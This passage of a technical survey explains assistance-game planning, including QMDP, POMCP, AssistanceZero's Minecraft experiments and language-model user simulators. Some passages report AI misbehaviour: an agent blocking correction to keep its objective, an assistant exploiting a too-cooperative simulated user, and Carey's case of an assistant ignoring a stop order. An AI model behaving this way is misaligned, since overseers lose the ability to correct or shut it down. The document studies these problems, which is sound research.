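Turner and colleagues give the example of a taxi driver waiting for a customer. Suppose waiting in the centre earns nothing, but the next trip from there is worth 1 on average. Running errands at the edge of town earns 0.05 per step, but the next trip is worth only 0.5. R′ is p in the centre and 0.05(1 − p) + 0.5p at the edge. If the driver must pick one place and stay there, keeping the options open in the centre is better when p is above 1/11, meaning the average wait is less than 11 steps. If errands earned nothing, the centre would be better for any p above zero.

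Keeping options open is not always safe. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent might prevent people from correcting it so it can keep pursuing its current objective. Their model cannot represent this because the announcement arrives whatever the assistant does.

They also used the formula to score two agents in small grid worlds, where each agent's task was to reach a target square. One pursued only this task. The other was also penalized for changing how well it could achieve a set of random goals. Turner and colleagues replaced the reward after ten steps and repeated the calculation with 1,000 random reward functions. The second agent scored higher 78% of the time in a world where an agent could push a crate irreversibly into a corner, and 49% of the time in a world where it could bump into a person. Neither agent was an exact solution to the game, so these results are better evidence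 about the penalty than about optimal play.

### A chain of four players

The QMDP assumption is exactly right if the human can reveal θ with a single action at no cost. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify a class of CIRL games, with the human moving first at each step, in which she can. Instead of searching for a fixed point between the two policies, as Fisac and colleagues do, their planner works through a short chain of player models:

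1. H0 is a Boltzmann-rational human who works as if alone.
2. R1 is a literal assistant that takes the human to be H0. It updates its belief by Bayes' rule and values each response by QMDP, assuming that both players will know θ from then on. It usually chooses the best response but sometimes makes mistakes.
3. H2 is a pedagogic human who expects to work with R1. She values an action both for its direct effect and for the response it is likely to produce.
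4. R3 is a pragmatic assistant that takes the human to be H2 and chooses its best response.

R3 is the assistant that actually acts. The other three exist only in its calculations.

### The block example

A human and an assistant are building a shape out of four blocks. They have already stacked two, and the human will place the third and the assistant the fourth. The human wants either a "wide" shape, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or a "tall" shape, which needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns a reward of 1 and each wrong block a reward of −1. Let b be the assistant's prior probability that the human wants the wide shape.

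Suppose she wants the wide shape and places her block at the side. A highly rational H0 would always do this for the wide shape and would do it half the time for the tall one. The literal assistant's belief in the wide shape therefore becomes

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

No degree of rationality can raise its belief above this ceiling. At b = 0.2 the ceiling is 1/3, so the literal assistant places its block on top and completes the tall shape. If she places her block on top instead, the assistant becomes certain that she wants the tall shape and completes it with a side block. Whenever b is below 1/3, the ceiling is below one half, and she cannot get the wide shape. For this reason, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the literal assistant incorrigible in the short term.

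The same thing can happen whenever two goals share a best action. If the true goal has k best actions and the only other possible goal has m, including all of those k, the ceiling is mb / (mb + k(1 − b)).

The pedagogic human breaks the tie between the two ways of starting the tall shape. Let x be the probability that R1 responds to a side block with another side block, and y the probability that it responds to a top block with another top block.

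| Human's block | Value if she wants wide | Value if she wants tall |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 2x | 2(1 − x) |
| Top | −2y | 2(1 − y) |

After a top block, R1 is sure that she wants the tall shape, so another top block would be a pure mistake. After a side block, R1 still gives the wide shape some probability, so it is more likely to add a second side block. This makes x larger than y. H2 therefore places a side block if she wants the wide shape and a top block if she wants the tall one. As her rationality increases, R3's belief in the wide shape after a side block tends to 1, even from a prior of 0.01. From the same prior, the literal assistant's belief could never exceed 0.02.

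The argument depends on R1 making mistakes. At b = 0.2, a perfectly rational R1 would complete the tall shape after either first move. A human who wanted that shape would have no reason to prefer either move, so a side block would no longer show that the human wanted the wide shape.

### When one round is enough

A game is action-separable at a given state and belief if it meets two conditions, both for highly rational players:

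- H2's best actions for each θ are different from her best actions for every other θ.
- After any of these actions, the players can still earn as much as if the assistant had known θ from the start.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that H2 and R3 are then a jointly optimal pair for the rest of the game, however long it lasts. The first condition means that a robot following R3 can infer θ as soon as the human has acted. The second means that the pair achieves the full-information value for every θ. No pair of policies can achieve more, so the planner doesn't need to add an H4 or an R5 to the chain.

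In the block example, the full-information value is 2 for both shapes. Two side blocks earn 2 for the wide shape, and a top block followed by a side block earns 2 for the tall one.

The algorithm computes R1's response to each human action, then finds H2's best actions for each θ. If two candidates share a best action, or if a signal would cost any reward, it reports that the game is not action-separable. Otherwise it returns a table that matches actions to candidates, and the assistant looks up the human's action in it. Given the full-information values, which come from ordinary MDPs, the running time is

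O(|Θ| · |Aᴴ| · |Aᴿ|)

With ten candidates, ten human actions and four assistant actions, this product is 400, whereas the coordinator's POMDP would have 40 billion actions at each step.

### How far the result reaches

Each candidate needs at least one human action of its own, so a game with six recipes and four human actions cannot be action-separable. The block game is not separable at the start either, because the human's first block is the same for both shapes. The office-supply game does not qualify because the human sometimes has to give up a little value to inform the assistant. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave for future work games in which one action gives only partial information.

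The theorem also assumes almost perfectly rational players. With b = 0.2 and R1's rationality parameter set to 1, R3's belief in the wide shape after a side block is 0.42 if the human's β is 2, 0.71 if it is 5 and 0.95 if it is 10. The result also depends on how noisy the planner makes R1. If R1's parameter is 10 instead of 1, R1 makes so few mistakes that a human who wants the tall shape gains only 0.0025 by starting with a top block. Even with β = 100, she would choose that block only about 56% of the time.

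Both players must also start from the same assumption about how she would act alone. H0's behaviour determines what each action means, which helps the players choose between equally good conventions, a problem that earlier methods left open. But this only works if the task itself favours one convention. In the earlier example with red and blue buttons, pressing a button achieves nothing for a person working alone, so H0 presses either at random and R1 learns nothing. H2 then has no reason to prefer one button, and the algorithm reports failure although a perfect convention exists.

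Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested the method only by calculation, on the two-goal block example. A real person who wants the tall shape might place the side block first without meaning anything by it, and R3 would then build the wrong shape. Researchers disagree about how fragile this makes pragmatic assistants in general.

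## Tree search and learned predictions of the human

Unlike QMDP, tree search plans for what the assistant may learn later. It stays tractable by simulating a limited number of possible futures from the current belief and focusing on the actions that have done best so far. The plan's quality depends on how well the planner simulates the human, and recent systems learn to predict her behavior from data.

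### POMCP

The standard tree search for POMDPs is POMCP, which Silver and Veness introduced in 2010. It builds a tree in which each node is a history, meaning a sequence of actions and observations. For every action at a node, it stores the number of simulations that have tried the action and the average reward they went on to earn. Each simulation has five steps:

1. Draw a world state and a reward parameter θ from the current belief.
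2. At each history h in the tree, choose the assistant's action with the highest score, as defined below.
3. Simulate the human's action and the next world state for the drawn θ, and move to the node for the new history.
4. On reaching a history that is not yet in the tree, add it and play random actions until the end.
5. Update the averages along the path with the reward that followed.

When time runs out, the assistant takes the action with the highest average. The score in step 2 is

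V(h, aᴿ) + c · √( log N(h) / N(h, aᴿ) )

where V is the average reward, N counts visits, and c sets how much the planner explores. Suppose c = 1 and the planner has tried one action 90 times with an average of 0.5 and another 10 times with an average of 0.4. Their scores are about 0.73 and 1.08, so it tries the second action next, in case the low average was bad luck.

The values of θ that reach a node in POMCP's tree form a particle belief, so POMCP doesn't need to apply Bayes' rule inside the tree. If it runs 1,000 simulations of the noisy human from the first section, starting from an even prior, about 350 of the 500 with soup (70%) and 50 of the 500 with a sandwich (10%) will reach the node where she has added a tomato. The share with soup at that node is 350/400 = 0.875, the same belief that Bayes' rule gave.

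The method scales well with the number of states, which it only samples, but poorly with the number of actions, because it has to try each one repeatedly. In a cooking game with four ingredients and four recipes, each player has five actions, so the coordinator has 5⁴ × 5 = 3,125 actions. A planner with 30,000 simulations averages fewer than ten tries per action at the first step.

### The CIRL version

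Malik and colleagues remove the decision rules from this search, as they do in their modified Bellman update, so the tree branches on the assistant's five actions instead of on 3,125 options. The planner still has to predict the human's actions from the values of those actions, but it has only estimates of these values during the search. For each θ, it keeps a running average V_θ(h, aᴿ, aᴴ) of the value of each human action.

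When a simulation samples soup as the recipe, the simulated human chooses her action using the soup averages plus an exploration bonus like the assistant's, and the result updates only those averages. In the two-step game, she may choose at random at first. Once the assistant starts responding to a tomato by choosing a tomato, the soup average for tomatoes rises. Simulated humans who want soup then choose tomatoes more often, which makes a tomato better evidence that the human wants soup. Adding recipes leaves fewer simulations for each one, but the computation required grows in proportion to the number of recipes, not exponentially.

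Malik and colleagues state that with enough exploration the estimated values converge to the optimal ones. They argue that the human's averages converge to her true values, after which the game is an ordinary POMDP and the theorem for POMCP applies. But her true values depend on how the assistant responds, and the search is learning those responses from her simulated behaviour. The two players could therefore get stuck in a suboptimal pair of policies, as in the example with the bell and the three kits, and the proof does not show how the search would escape.

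The adapted search did better than plain POMCP in the experiments, which also tested FV-POMCP, a version of POMCP for teams whose members can observe one another's behaviour. With four ingredients, four recipes and 30,000 simulations, the average values were 0.631 for the adapted search, 0.511 for FV-POMCP and 0.429 for POMCP. If discounting was the same as in the PBVI test, these values correspond to making the right meal about 70%, 57% and 48% of the time. The results varied widely (±0.221 for the adapted search), so this comparison alone is weak evidence.

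The differences were clearer in games with more actions. With two recipes and six or seven ingredients, only the adapted search solved the game in 30,000 simulations. The largest game had about 10¹⁰ states. In a second test, a human and a Mars rover took turns steering the rover towards rocks whose scientific value only the human knew. When the rover could move more than one square per turn, the two standard methods ran out of memory. The adapted search found the optimal policy within two hours when each player could move it two squares per turn.

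This method needs many simulations with the same goal θ to make each average reliable. If there are more possible goals than the planner could ever simulate, it will almost never draw the same one twice.

### A building game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

Laidlaw and colleagues designed a game of this kind, the Minecraft Building Assistance Game. A human and an assistant build a house together on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each of which holds one of ten block types, including air. The human can see a blueprint of the house and the assistant can't. The reward parameter θ is the whole blueprint, so it has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible values. Earlier work on assistance games used fewer than 20 possible goals.

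At each step, both players can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. A correct placement or break earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1. Some useful work, such as digging the foundation, requires little knowledge of the blueprint, while adding the final decorations requires a lot. The houses come from a collection built by people in Minecraft, and the tests use houses that the assistant did not encounter in training.

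Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it earns, without planning. With a fixed model of the human, the basic version built nothing useful. They suggest two reasons. The shared reward depends heavily on what the human does, so it provides little information about the assistant's own choices. Also, most blocks the assistant places early in training are wrong, so it learns to place almost none.

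Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this changes the game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from acting so it could do the work itself.

### Four predictions from one network

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, which combines tree search with a neural network and reached superhuman strength at Go and chess. AlphaZero's search needs to know the reward and the next state that follow each move. An assistant knows neither, since the reward depends on θ and the next state depends on the human. AssistanceZero therefore trains a network with memory that takes the history of play h as input and has four outputs, or heads:

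- a policy π(aᴿ | h), which suggests actions for the assistant;
- a value V̂(h), which estimates the reward still to come;
- a prediction p̂(θ | h) of the blueprint;
- a prediction p̂(aᴴ | h) of the human's next action.

The program plays many games with a simulated human, using tree search to choose the assistant's actions. It then adjusts the network to reduce the following loss, averaged over the time steps:

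λ₁ · KL(π_search ‖ π) + λ₂ · (V̂ − G)² − λ₃ · log p̂(θ | h) + λ₄ · KL(p̂ ‖ p̂_old) − λ₅ · log p̂(aᴴ | h)

The first term moves the policy towards the actions that the search preferred. In the second term, G is the discounted reward that actually followed. The third term penalises the network for giving low probability to the true blueprint, and the fifth does the same for the human's actual next action. Training can use the true blueprint because the program sets up each game, but the assistant never receives it as input.

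The fourth term keeps the network's new blueprint predictions close to those it made when the program played the game. Without it, the network tended to overfit to the latest houses. The weights were λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 0.01, λ₃ = 3 and λ₅ = 1, and λ₄ rose from 0 to 30 during training. Training took about 8.2 million time steps, or about 5,500 games of the maximum length.

### Searching with predicted rewards

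Each simulation in the search starts from the current history and picks the assistant action with the highest

Q(h, aᴿ) + c · π(aᴿ | h) · √N(h) / (1 + N(h, aᴿ))

Here Q is the average value found so far, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The policy head concentrates the search on plausible actions, which matters because the game has more than 20,000 possible actions. The search then draws a human action from the network's prediction, adds both actions to the history and repeats. When it reaches a new history, it uses the value head's estimate instead of playing random actions to the end.

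POMCP draws one θ and keeps it for the whole simulation. AssistanceZero instead averages the reward over its predicted distribution:

R̂ = Σ p̂(θ | h′) · R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

where h′ is the history after both actions. Each simulated human action changes h′, so it also changes the predicted blueprint. The search can therefore take account of what the assistant would learn from her next action.

In the building game, the reward is the sum of one part for the human's action and one for the assistant's, which allows a less noisy estimate. Suppose the network gives probability 0.5 that a spot should be stone and 0.5 that it should be empty. Placing stone there is then worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 on average. But if the human places it, she probably knows that it belongs there. The prediction after her action might be 0.95, which makes her move worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. The search therefore values her action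 using the later prediction, h′.

The assistant's own action reveals nothing about θ, so the search can use the earlier prediction, h, to estimate that action's value. This gives the same value on average, without the random variation from the simulated human action.

### One distribution for each block

Because 10⁴⁰⁰ blueprints are too many to list, the network outputs a separate distribution over the ten block types for each of the 1,100 locations, or 11,000 numbers. Like any factored belief, this discards information about which blocks tend to occur together.

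For example, suppose the walls are five blocks high with probability 0.6 and four blocks high otherwise. The fifth row contains ten blocks, so either all ten belong in the house or none do. The network can only output a separate probability for each block, which is 0.6 for all ten. If a planner treated these probabilities as independent, it would compute a probability of 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006, that all ten belong.

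The reward in this game is a sum over blocks, so the mistake doesn't change the value the planner calculates for a fixed set of placements. Building the whole fifth row earns 10 with probability 0.6 and loses 10 with probability 0.4, so it is worth 2 on average. Adding up the expected rewards of the ten blocks separately also gives 10 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 2. If the reward were all-or-nothing, as in the cooking game, with 1 for a perfect house and 0 for any other, a planner using the separate probabilities would undervalue completing the row by a factor of about 100.

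The network also uses the connections between blocks when it learns from the human. In the earlier nuts and mushrooms example, the assistant lost a correlation because it updated two stored probabilities separately. AssistanceZero's network instead recomputes its predictions from the history of play, so if the human places one block in the fifth row, a well-trained network can raise the probability of the other nine at once. Each block's probability can therefore be correct even though the separate probabilities don't describe whole houses.

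Predicting the human's actions separately helps for the same reason. If the search sampled a blueprint one block at a time, it would typically have about six blocks scattered along the fifth row, and the simulated human would build a ragged wall. Predicting her next action directly avoids this.

### Results with a simulated human

Laidlaw and colleagues tested each assistant in 1,000 games with a human model that imitates real players. The table shows how much of the house the assistant and the human model completed together, how many blocks the human model placed or broke, and how much of the house the assistant built.

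| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, basic version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero without search in the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

AssistanceZero reduced the human's work by about a fifth, and the pair completed more of the house. Removing the search at test time made no measurable difference. The search had already shaped the policy head during training, when it ran 100 simulations per decision. In the tests it ran only 20, about as many as an older graphics card could run in real time. An assistant can therefore do the computationally heavy planning during training and afterwards choose each action with a single pass through the network.

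Laidlaw and colleagues also trained PPO to predict the blueprint. The best PPO version with this extra task built 2.8% of the house, compared with 7.2% for the best version without it. This supports their view that the assistant needs to use its predictions for planning. A version of AssistanceZero whose network had no memory built nothing useful, as one would expect when the assistant has to infer θ from past actions.

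### Choosing a model of the human

These results depend on a simulated human, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight ways to build one. They recorded five people playing 18 games, half of them alone and half with an experienced Minecraft player as the assistant. The eight models fall into three groups:

- Two models learn to earn as much reward as possible, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero.
- Three models use behaviour cloning, which means that a network learns to predict what the recorded people did. One learned from the games played alone, one from the games with an assistant and one from both.
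- Three models use piKL, a tree search that starts from the predictions of a behaviour cloning model and favours actions that are both humanlike and rewarding. There is one for each behaviour cloning model.

The next table compares four of them with the recorded people. Prediction error is the cross entropy on games with an assistant, and it is lower when a model gives higher probability to what people did.

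| Human model | Prediction error | House built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.24 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.52 | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning, all games | 1.99 | 41% |
| piKL, all games | 2.20 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward-maximising models built much faster than people and predicted them poorly. Behaviour cloning predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated over a long game and left it far behind real players. The piKL model was slightly less accurate than behaviour cloning but built at nearly the human pace. Designers can adjust this balance by changing how strongly the search follows the cloned predictions.

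Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all the others. Assistants trained with the piKL models did best overall, and those trained with the PPO and AlphaZero models did worst. For their remaining experiments, the researchers used the piKL model based on all the games. But five people are a small sample, and four of them had played Minecraft before.

### Comparison with imitation, and tests with people

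Most AI assistants learn first by predicting human-written text and then by imitating good assistant responses. Laidlaw and colleagues built two Minecraft assistants in a similar way. The first learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict a builder's next action without seeing the blueprint. They then fine-tuned it on recordings of the expert human assistant to produce the second.

With the piKL human model, the fine-tuned assistant built 2.9% of the house and AssistanceZero built 26%. The human model needed 245 actions alone, 241 with the fine-tuned assistant and 179 with AssistanceZero. The fine-tuned assistant learned from only nine games of expert play, so more recordings might narrow the gap. The experiments did not include a comparison with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual next stage in training language models.

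In a study with sixteen people, each participant built a house once for practice and then four more times in random order: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. They did not know which assistant they were working with. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the helpfulness of the fine-tuned assistant at 1.7, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and the human expert at 4.0. They placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone.

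Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. For example, after a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant broke others that were wrong for the same reason. This is good evidence that the method works with people it was not trained on. But the task suits the method unusually well, because players could see exactly what they wanted and almost every mistake was easy to undo.

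AssistanceZero computes a best response to a fixed model of the human, not the joint optimum. The piKL model of the human plans as though the assistant will never act, so any teaching in its behaviour must come from the recorded games rather than from planning. A joint optimum might include signals that the recorded players never used, such as placing a single block to show the assistant how high to build every wall.

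The method is also not guaranteed to find the best response. Errors in any of the four predictions can lead the search to worse actions, and no theorem bounds the resulting loss of reward. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues write that both AssistanceZero and the solvers of Malik and colleagues perform well empirically, but that designing algorithms that provably learn to play optimally is an open problem.

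### Training language models with simulated users

Laidlaw and colleagues end with a proposal for language models, in which the actions would be chat messages and θ would be a written description of what the user wants. One language model would play the user, and another, with access to θ, would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask questions. It would also gain less by fooling the user, since the judge would still give it a low reward.

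Several projects in 2026 have a similar structure. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, a language model extracts users' goals from real conversations. A simulated user receives one of these goals and talks to an assistant that can see only the conversation. A judge that knows the goal provides the reward. In CIRL terms, this is an assistance POMDP in which the simulated user is the fixed human policy. The paper warns that an assistant trained against a role-playing language model may fail with real people, whose conversations vary more.

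*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) gives evidence that, as in Minecraft, an assistant's performance depends on the model of the human used to train it. The paper compares 1.5-billion-parameter assistants trained against three simulated users, all built on the same 4-billion-parameter model, with the learning task otherwise the same. On 1,024 test tasks with checklists of requirements, every trained assistant did better than the original one, and the best results came from simulators trained with the paper's own method.

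An assistant can also learn to exploit the way a simulated user responds. In preliminary experiments for *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the assistant learned to ask generic questions, such as whether the user had anything to add. The simulated user was so cooperative that it answered each one by revealing the next part of its hidden goal, so asking them was a good policy with that simulator. The researchers switched to a stricter simulator for training so that the assistant would learn to ask more specific questions.

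These systems use reinforcement learning without tree search, the approach that failed in Minecraft. It probably works better here partly because a language model can predict a good deal about what people want before this training begins, whereas the Minecraft assistant had to learn this from scratch.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) avoids inferring the human's goal, so it needs no belief over Θ. It trains a coding assistant to increase the effect of the programmer's own next actions. Roughly, the assistant writes the parts of the code that the programmer would predictably have written and leaves the choices to her. The paper tests this approach only on competitive programming problems.

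### Deciding when to ask

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, plan during the conversation instead of training the assistant in advance. They define a conversational assistance game and fix a model of the user, which again gives an assistance POMDP. Since existing solvers can't handle goals and actions written in ordinary language, their system, REVOIR, looks ahead by only one question:

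1. A language model proposes possible meanings of the user's request (five in the question-answering tests) and weights them by how well they fit the conversation.
2. It proposes several questions. For each one, it simulates the user's answer under the possible meanings, updates the weights and estimates how good its best response would then be.
3. It subtracts the cost of the user's time, which grows with the length of the messages.
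4. It asks the best question if that is worth more than acting now, and otherwise acts.

If the user can correct the assistant, the assistant can also learn by acting. Suppose a user asks when a film came out, and two films share the title. She means the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4. The right answer adds 1 to the reward, and each question or correction subtracts 0.1.

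| Situation | Ask first | Answer now |
|---|---|---|
| The answer ends the conversation | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| The user can correct the answer | 0.9 | 0.96 |

The assistant should ask if it has only one chance, but answering is better if the user can correct it, because she has to do so only 40% of the time.

In tests on ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR gave better answers than assistants that reasoned in words about whether to ask. Methods that asked questions to reduce uncertainty came close to its accuracy when the answer ended the conversation, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Letting the assistants that reasoned in words think for longer did not reliably help, and it generally led them to ask fewer questions. In tests with a smaller model, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections combined when users could correct it.

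The second test was a simulated kitchen in which the assistant prepares meals for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users. An assistant fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as an assistant that always asked, but it asked one eleventh as many questions. Storing a separate belief for each preference helped substantially, although a single belief over whole sets of preferences still did well when examples were available.

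All the users in these tests were language models. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked the simulated user in the factual test against human annotators, who agreed with its decision to accept or reject an answer in 72 of 89 cases. REVOIR's model of the user differed from the simulator, so the tests did not give REVOIR a perfect model of the user.

Looking only one question ahead can also make the assistant answer too early. Suppose a request has four equally likely meanings, and each yes-or-no question can rule out half of those that remain. A vague answer earns a reward of 0.6 whatever the user meant, a specific answer earns 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise, and each question reduces the reward by 0.1. After one question, a specific answer would be right only half the time, so the vague answer would still be better, and asking would have reduced its reward to 0.5. REVOIR would therefore give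 the vague answer at once, although asking two questions and then answering correctly would earn 0.8.

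## When the assumptions about the hidden reward are false

All these planning methods rely on the four assumptions from the first section: that Θ contains the true reward parameter, that this parameter stays fixed, that the human knows it, and that the assistant has a correct model of how she acts. If any of these is false, more computation may not help, because the planner is solving the wrong problem.

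### When no candidate is right

Suppose an assistant considers only soup and a sandwich, with even odds, and the person actually wants a tomato salad. Each action she takes would have probability 0.4 if she wanted soup and 0.2 if she wanted a sandwich. Each action therefore doubles the odds on soup, so after ten actions they are 1,024 to 1.

The error arises when Bayes' rule rescales the belief by dividing by the total probability of her actions. That total measures how well the candidates as a group predicted her, and the division removes this information. If the probabilities had been 0.04 and 0.02, the odds would still have reached 1,024 to 1, although neither recipe would have predicted her actions well.

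Once the assistant is this confident, it has no reason to ask. Suppose the right meal gives a reward of 1, a wrong one gives −1, and asking a question reduces the reward by 0.1 and gets a truthful answer. The planner assigns a value of 0.9 to asking and 2b − 1 to making soup, where b is the probability it assigns to soup. It stops asking once b exceeds 0.95, which happens after her fifth action. The expected reward for making soup is then about 0.94, but the actual reward is −1.

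The assistant could have recovered with even a very small prior on the right candidate. If it had started out thinking salad was a thousand times less likely than soup, and each of her actions had probability 0.8 under salad, it would have considered the two about equally likely after ten actions.

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studies this problem for people who correct a robot arm by pushing it. For example, a robot carrying coffee might consider only how high its user wants the cup. If she pushes the arm away from her laptop and also lowers it a little, the robot would wrongly learn that she likes the cup low. The paper's method checks how efficient the push would be under the candidate reward that fits it best. A sideways push is a poor way to lower a cup, so the robot infers a low β, meaning that her behavior looks nearly random under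 the rewards it considers, and it learns little from the push.

For a Boltzmann-rational human, the logarithm of the odds is proportional to β if the normalising constants are the same for both candidates. Cutting β to a tenth of its value would therefore reduce the odds after those ten actions from 1,024:1 to 2:1. In a study with human participants and a real robot arm, the method reduced this kind of unintended learning.

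Lazarski and Fernández Fisac rely on the same idea when they exclude from their analysis any action that is very unlikely under every goal. They expect a robot that saw such an action to lose confidence and choose not to act.

However, this check detects a missing candidate only when the existing candidates fit her behavior badly. Someone making a tomato salad may behave very much like someone making soup, and then β stays high. A low β is also ambiguous, because she may be careless or Θ may be incomplete. The assistant should watch for longer if she is careless, but that won't help if Θ is incomplete. In that case, it needs to ask an open question whose answer can add a candidate.

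The same problem can make an assistant ignore an order to stop. An assistant that is unsure what the human wants has a reason to obey, because the order is evidence that continuing would be bad. But it can be evidence of this only if continuing is bad under some candidate in Θ. Suppose continuing is worth 1 under one candidate and 0.5 under the other, and stopping is worth 0. However the order changes the assistant's belief, it still expects continuing to be worth at least 0.5, so it treats the order as a mistake and carries on. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey (2018) constructs scenarios in which errors in the parameterised reward function remove this incentive to obey. He argues for systems that follow shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified module works correctly, rather than that the whole prior and reward function are correct.

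### Misreading the human

If the model of the human is wrong, the planner uses the wrong likelihood in Bayes' rule and mispredicts her future actions. Malik and colleagues tested how much this matters in a cooking game with three ingredients and four recipes. They varied how the simulated human behaved and what the assistant assumed about her. The table shows how often the pair made the right meal.

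| Actual human | Assumed: pedagogic, rational | Assumed: pedagogic, noisy | Assumed: works as if alone, rational | Assumed: works as if alone, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic, rational | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Pedagogic, noisy | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Works as if alone, rational | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Works as if alone, noisy | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

The human's actual behaviour affected success much more than the assistant's assumption about it. Averaged over the four assumptions, the pair succeeded more than 90% of the time with either pedagogic human, about 70% with the rational human who worked as if alone, and about 40% with the noisy human who did the same. When the human was pedagogic, the assistant did worst if it assumed a noisy human working as if alone, presumably because it then inferred too little from clear signals.

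Small differences in the table probably mean little. With the rational human who worked as if alone, the assistant did better with a wrong model (74%) than with the correct one (70%). An exact best response to the correct model can't do worse on average, so the 4-point gap must come from chance or approximate planning.

A follow-up experiment added humans who liked to wait, receiving an extra reward of 0.25 each time they did so. Waiting is a deliberate signal in some optimal solutions, so a person who likes waiting can send that signal by accident. Pedagogic humans still did much better overall. But these humans were programs that computed how to teach, and real people may teach less well.

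### Is it safer to assume that people are teaching?

Milli and Dragan prove a general ranking for games in which both players share the reward. Write U(human, assistant) for the expected reward of a pair. Then

U(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic)

The first and last inequalities hold because each assistant is a best response to the human it assumes. The middle one holds because the pedagogic human adapts to the literal assistant, so she does at least as well with it as the literal human would. Her way of teaching doesn't have to be the best possible, as long as it is no worse than not teaching. So an assistant that mistakes a literal human for a teacher never gets a higher reward than one that mistakes a teacher for a literal human.

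Suppose both players in the block game from the section on QMDP are highly rational, and the prior probability of the wide shape is again 0.2. The literal assistant then always completes the tall shape, while the pragmatic assistant treats a side block as a signal for the wide shape.

| Human | Assistant | Reward if wide | Reward if tall | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
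| Pedagogic | Literal | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal | Literal | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |

The averages follow the ranking, but the ranking compares the two mistakes across different humans, and a designer chooses the assistant, not the human. In this game, the pragmatic assistant gains 0.4 with a teacher and loses 0.4 with a literal human, so it is the better choice if more than half of the users teach. The break-even point may differ in other games.

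Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan that pragmatic assistants respond more to what people do, whether or not the model of the human is accurate. The table supports this in one respect. A person who wants the wide shape always gets it from the pragmatic assistant and can never get it from the literal one. The literal human who wants the tall shape does worse as a result, because half the time she starts with a side block by chance. So the choice depends partly on whether the designer cares more about average reward or about making every goal achievable. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac did not test their assistant with literal humans.

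Milli and Dragan also used data from 60 people who had moved through small grids of coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or subtracted 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. In half the conditions participants did the task, and in the other half they taught it, knowing that a learner would see their moves and that they would receive a bonus for the learner's points. The assistant then had to guess the reward function from the moves.

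The literal assistant guessed more accurately in both conditions, although its advantage with people who were trying to teach was not statistically significant. This was surprising, because the pragmatic assistant used a model from cognitive science that had been fitted to the same kind of data. When programs that followed the model replaced the people, the pragmatic assistant did better, as the theory predicts.

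One reason is that not everyone in the teaching condition taught. The pedagogic model described only 70% of the people in that condition better than the literal model did. In simulations with that mixture of people, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy dropped to 90% and the literal assistant's hardly changed. But the pragmatic assistant would still have been ahead, so people must also have differed from the model in ways nobody had identified.

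### Better predictions can lead to worse inferences

Milli and Dragan tried to improve the pragmatic assistant's guesses about the reward by using a more accurate model of people, one that mixes literal and pedagogic behaviour. The model predicted people in the teaching condition much better, but the assistant's guesses did not improve.

A better predictor can even be worse for inference. In a small example of this, there are two equally likely reward parameters and three possible actions, and both models agree about the first parameter.

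| Reward parameter | Action | Times observed | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | x₁ | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| θ₁ | x₂ | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| θ₂ | x₂ | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| θ₂ | x₃ | 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 makes the nine observed actions four times as probable as model 2 does, mainly because it is better at predicting x₃. But both models agree that only θ₂ can produce x₃, so this advantage is useless for inferring θ. The only ambiguous action is x₂. Model 1 gives each parameter probability 1/2 after seeing it, while model 2 gives θ₂ probability 2/3, which is right two times out of three. The product of the probabilities given to the true parameters is 0.125 for model 1 and 0.148 for model 2. (The formula printed in the paper has one factor of 2/3 too many, but its conclusion is correct.)

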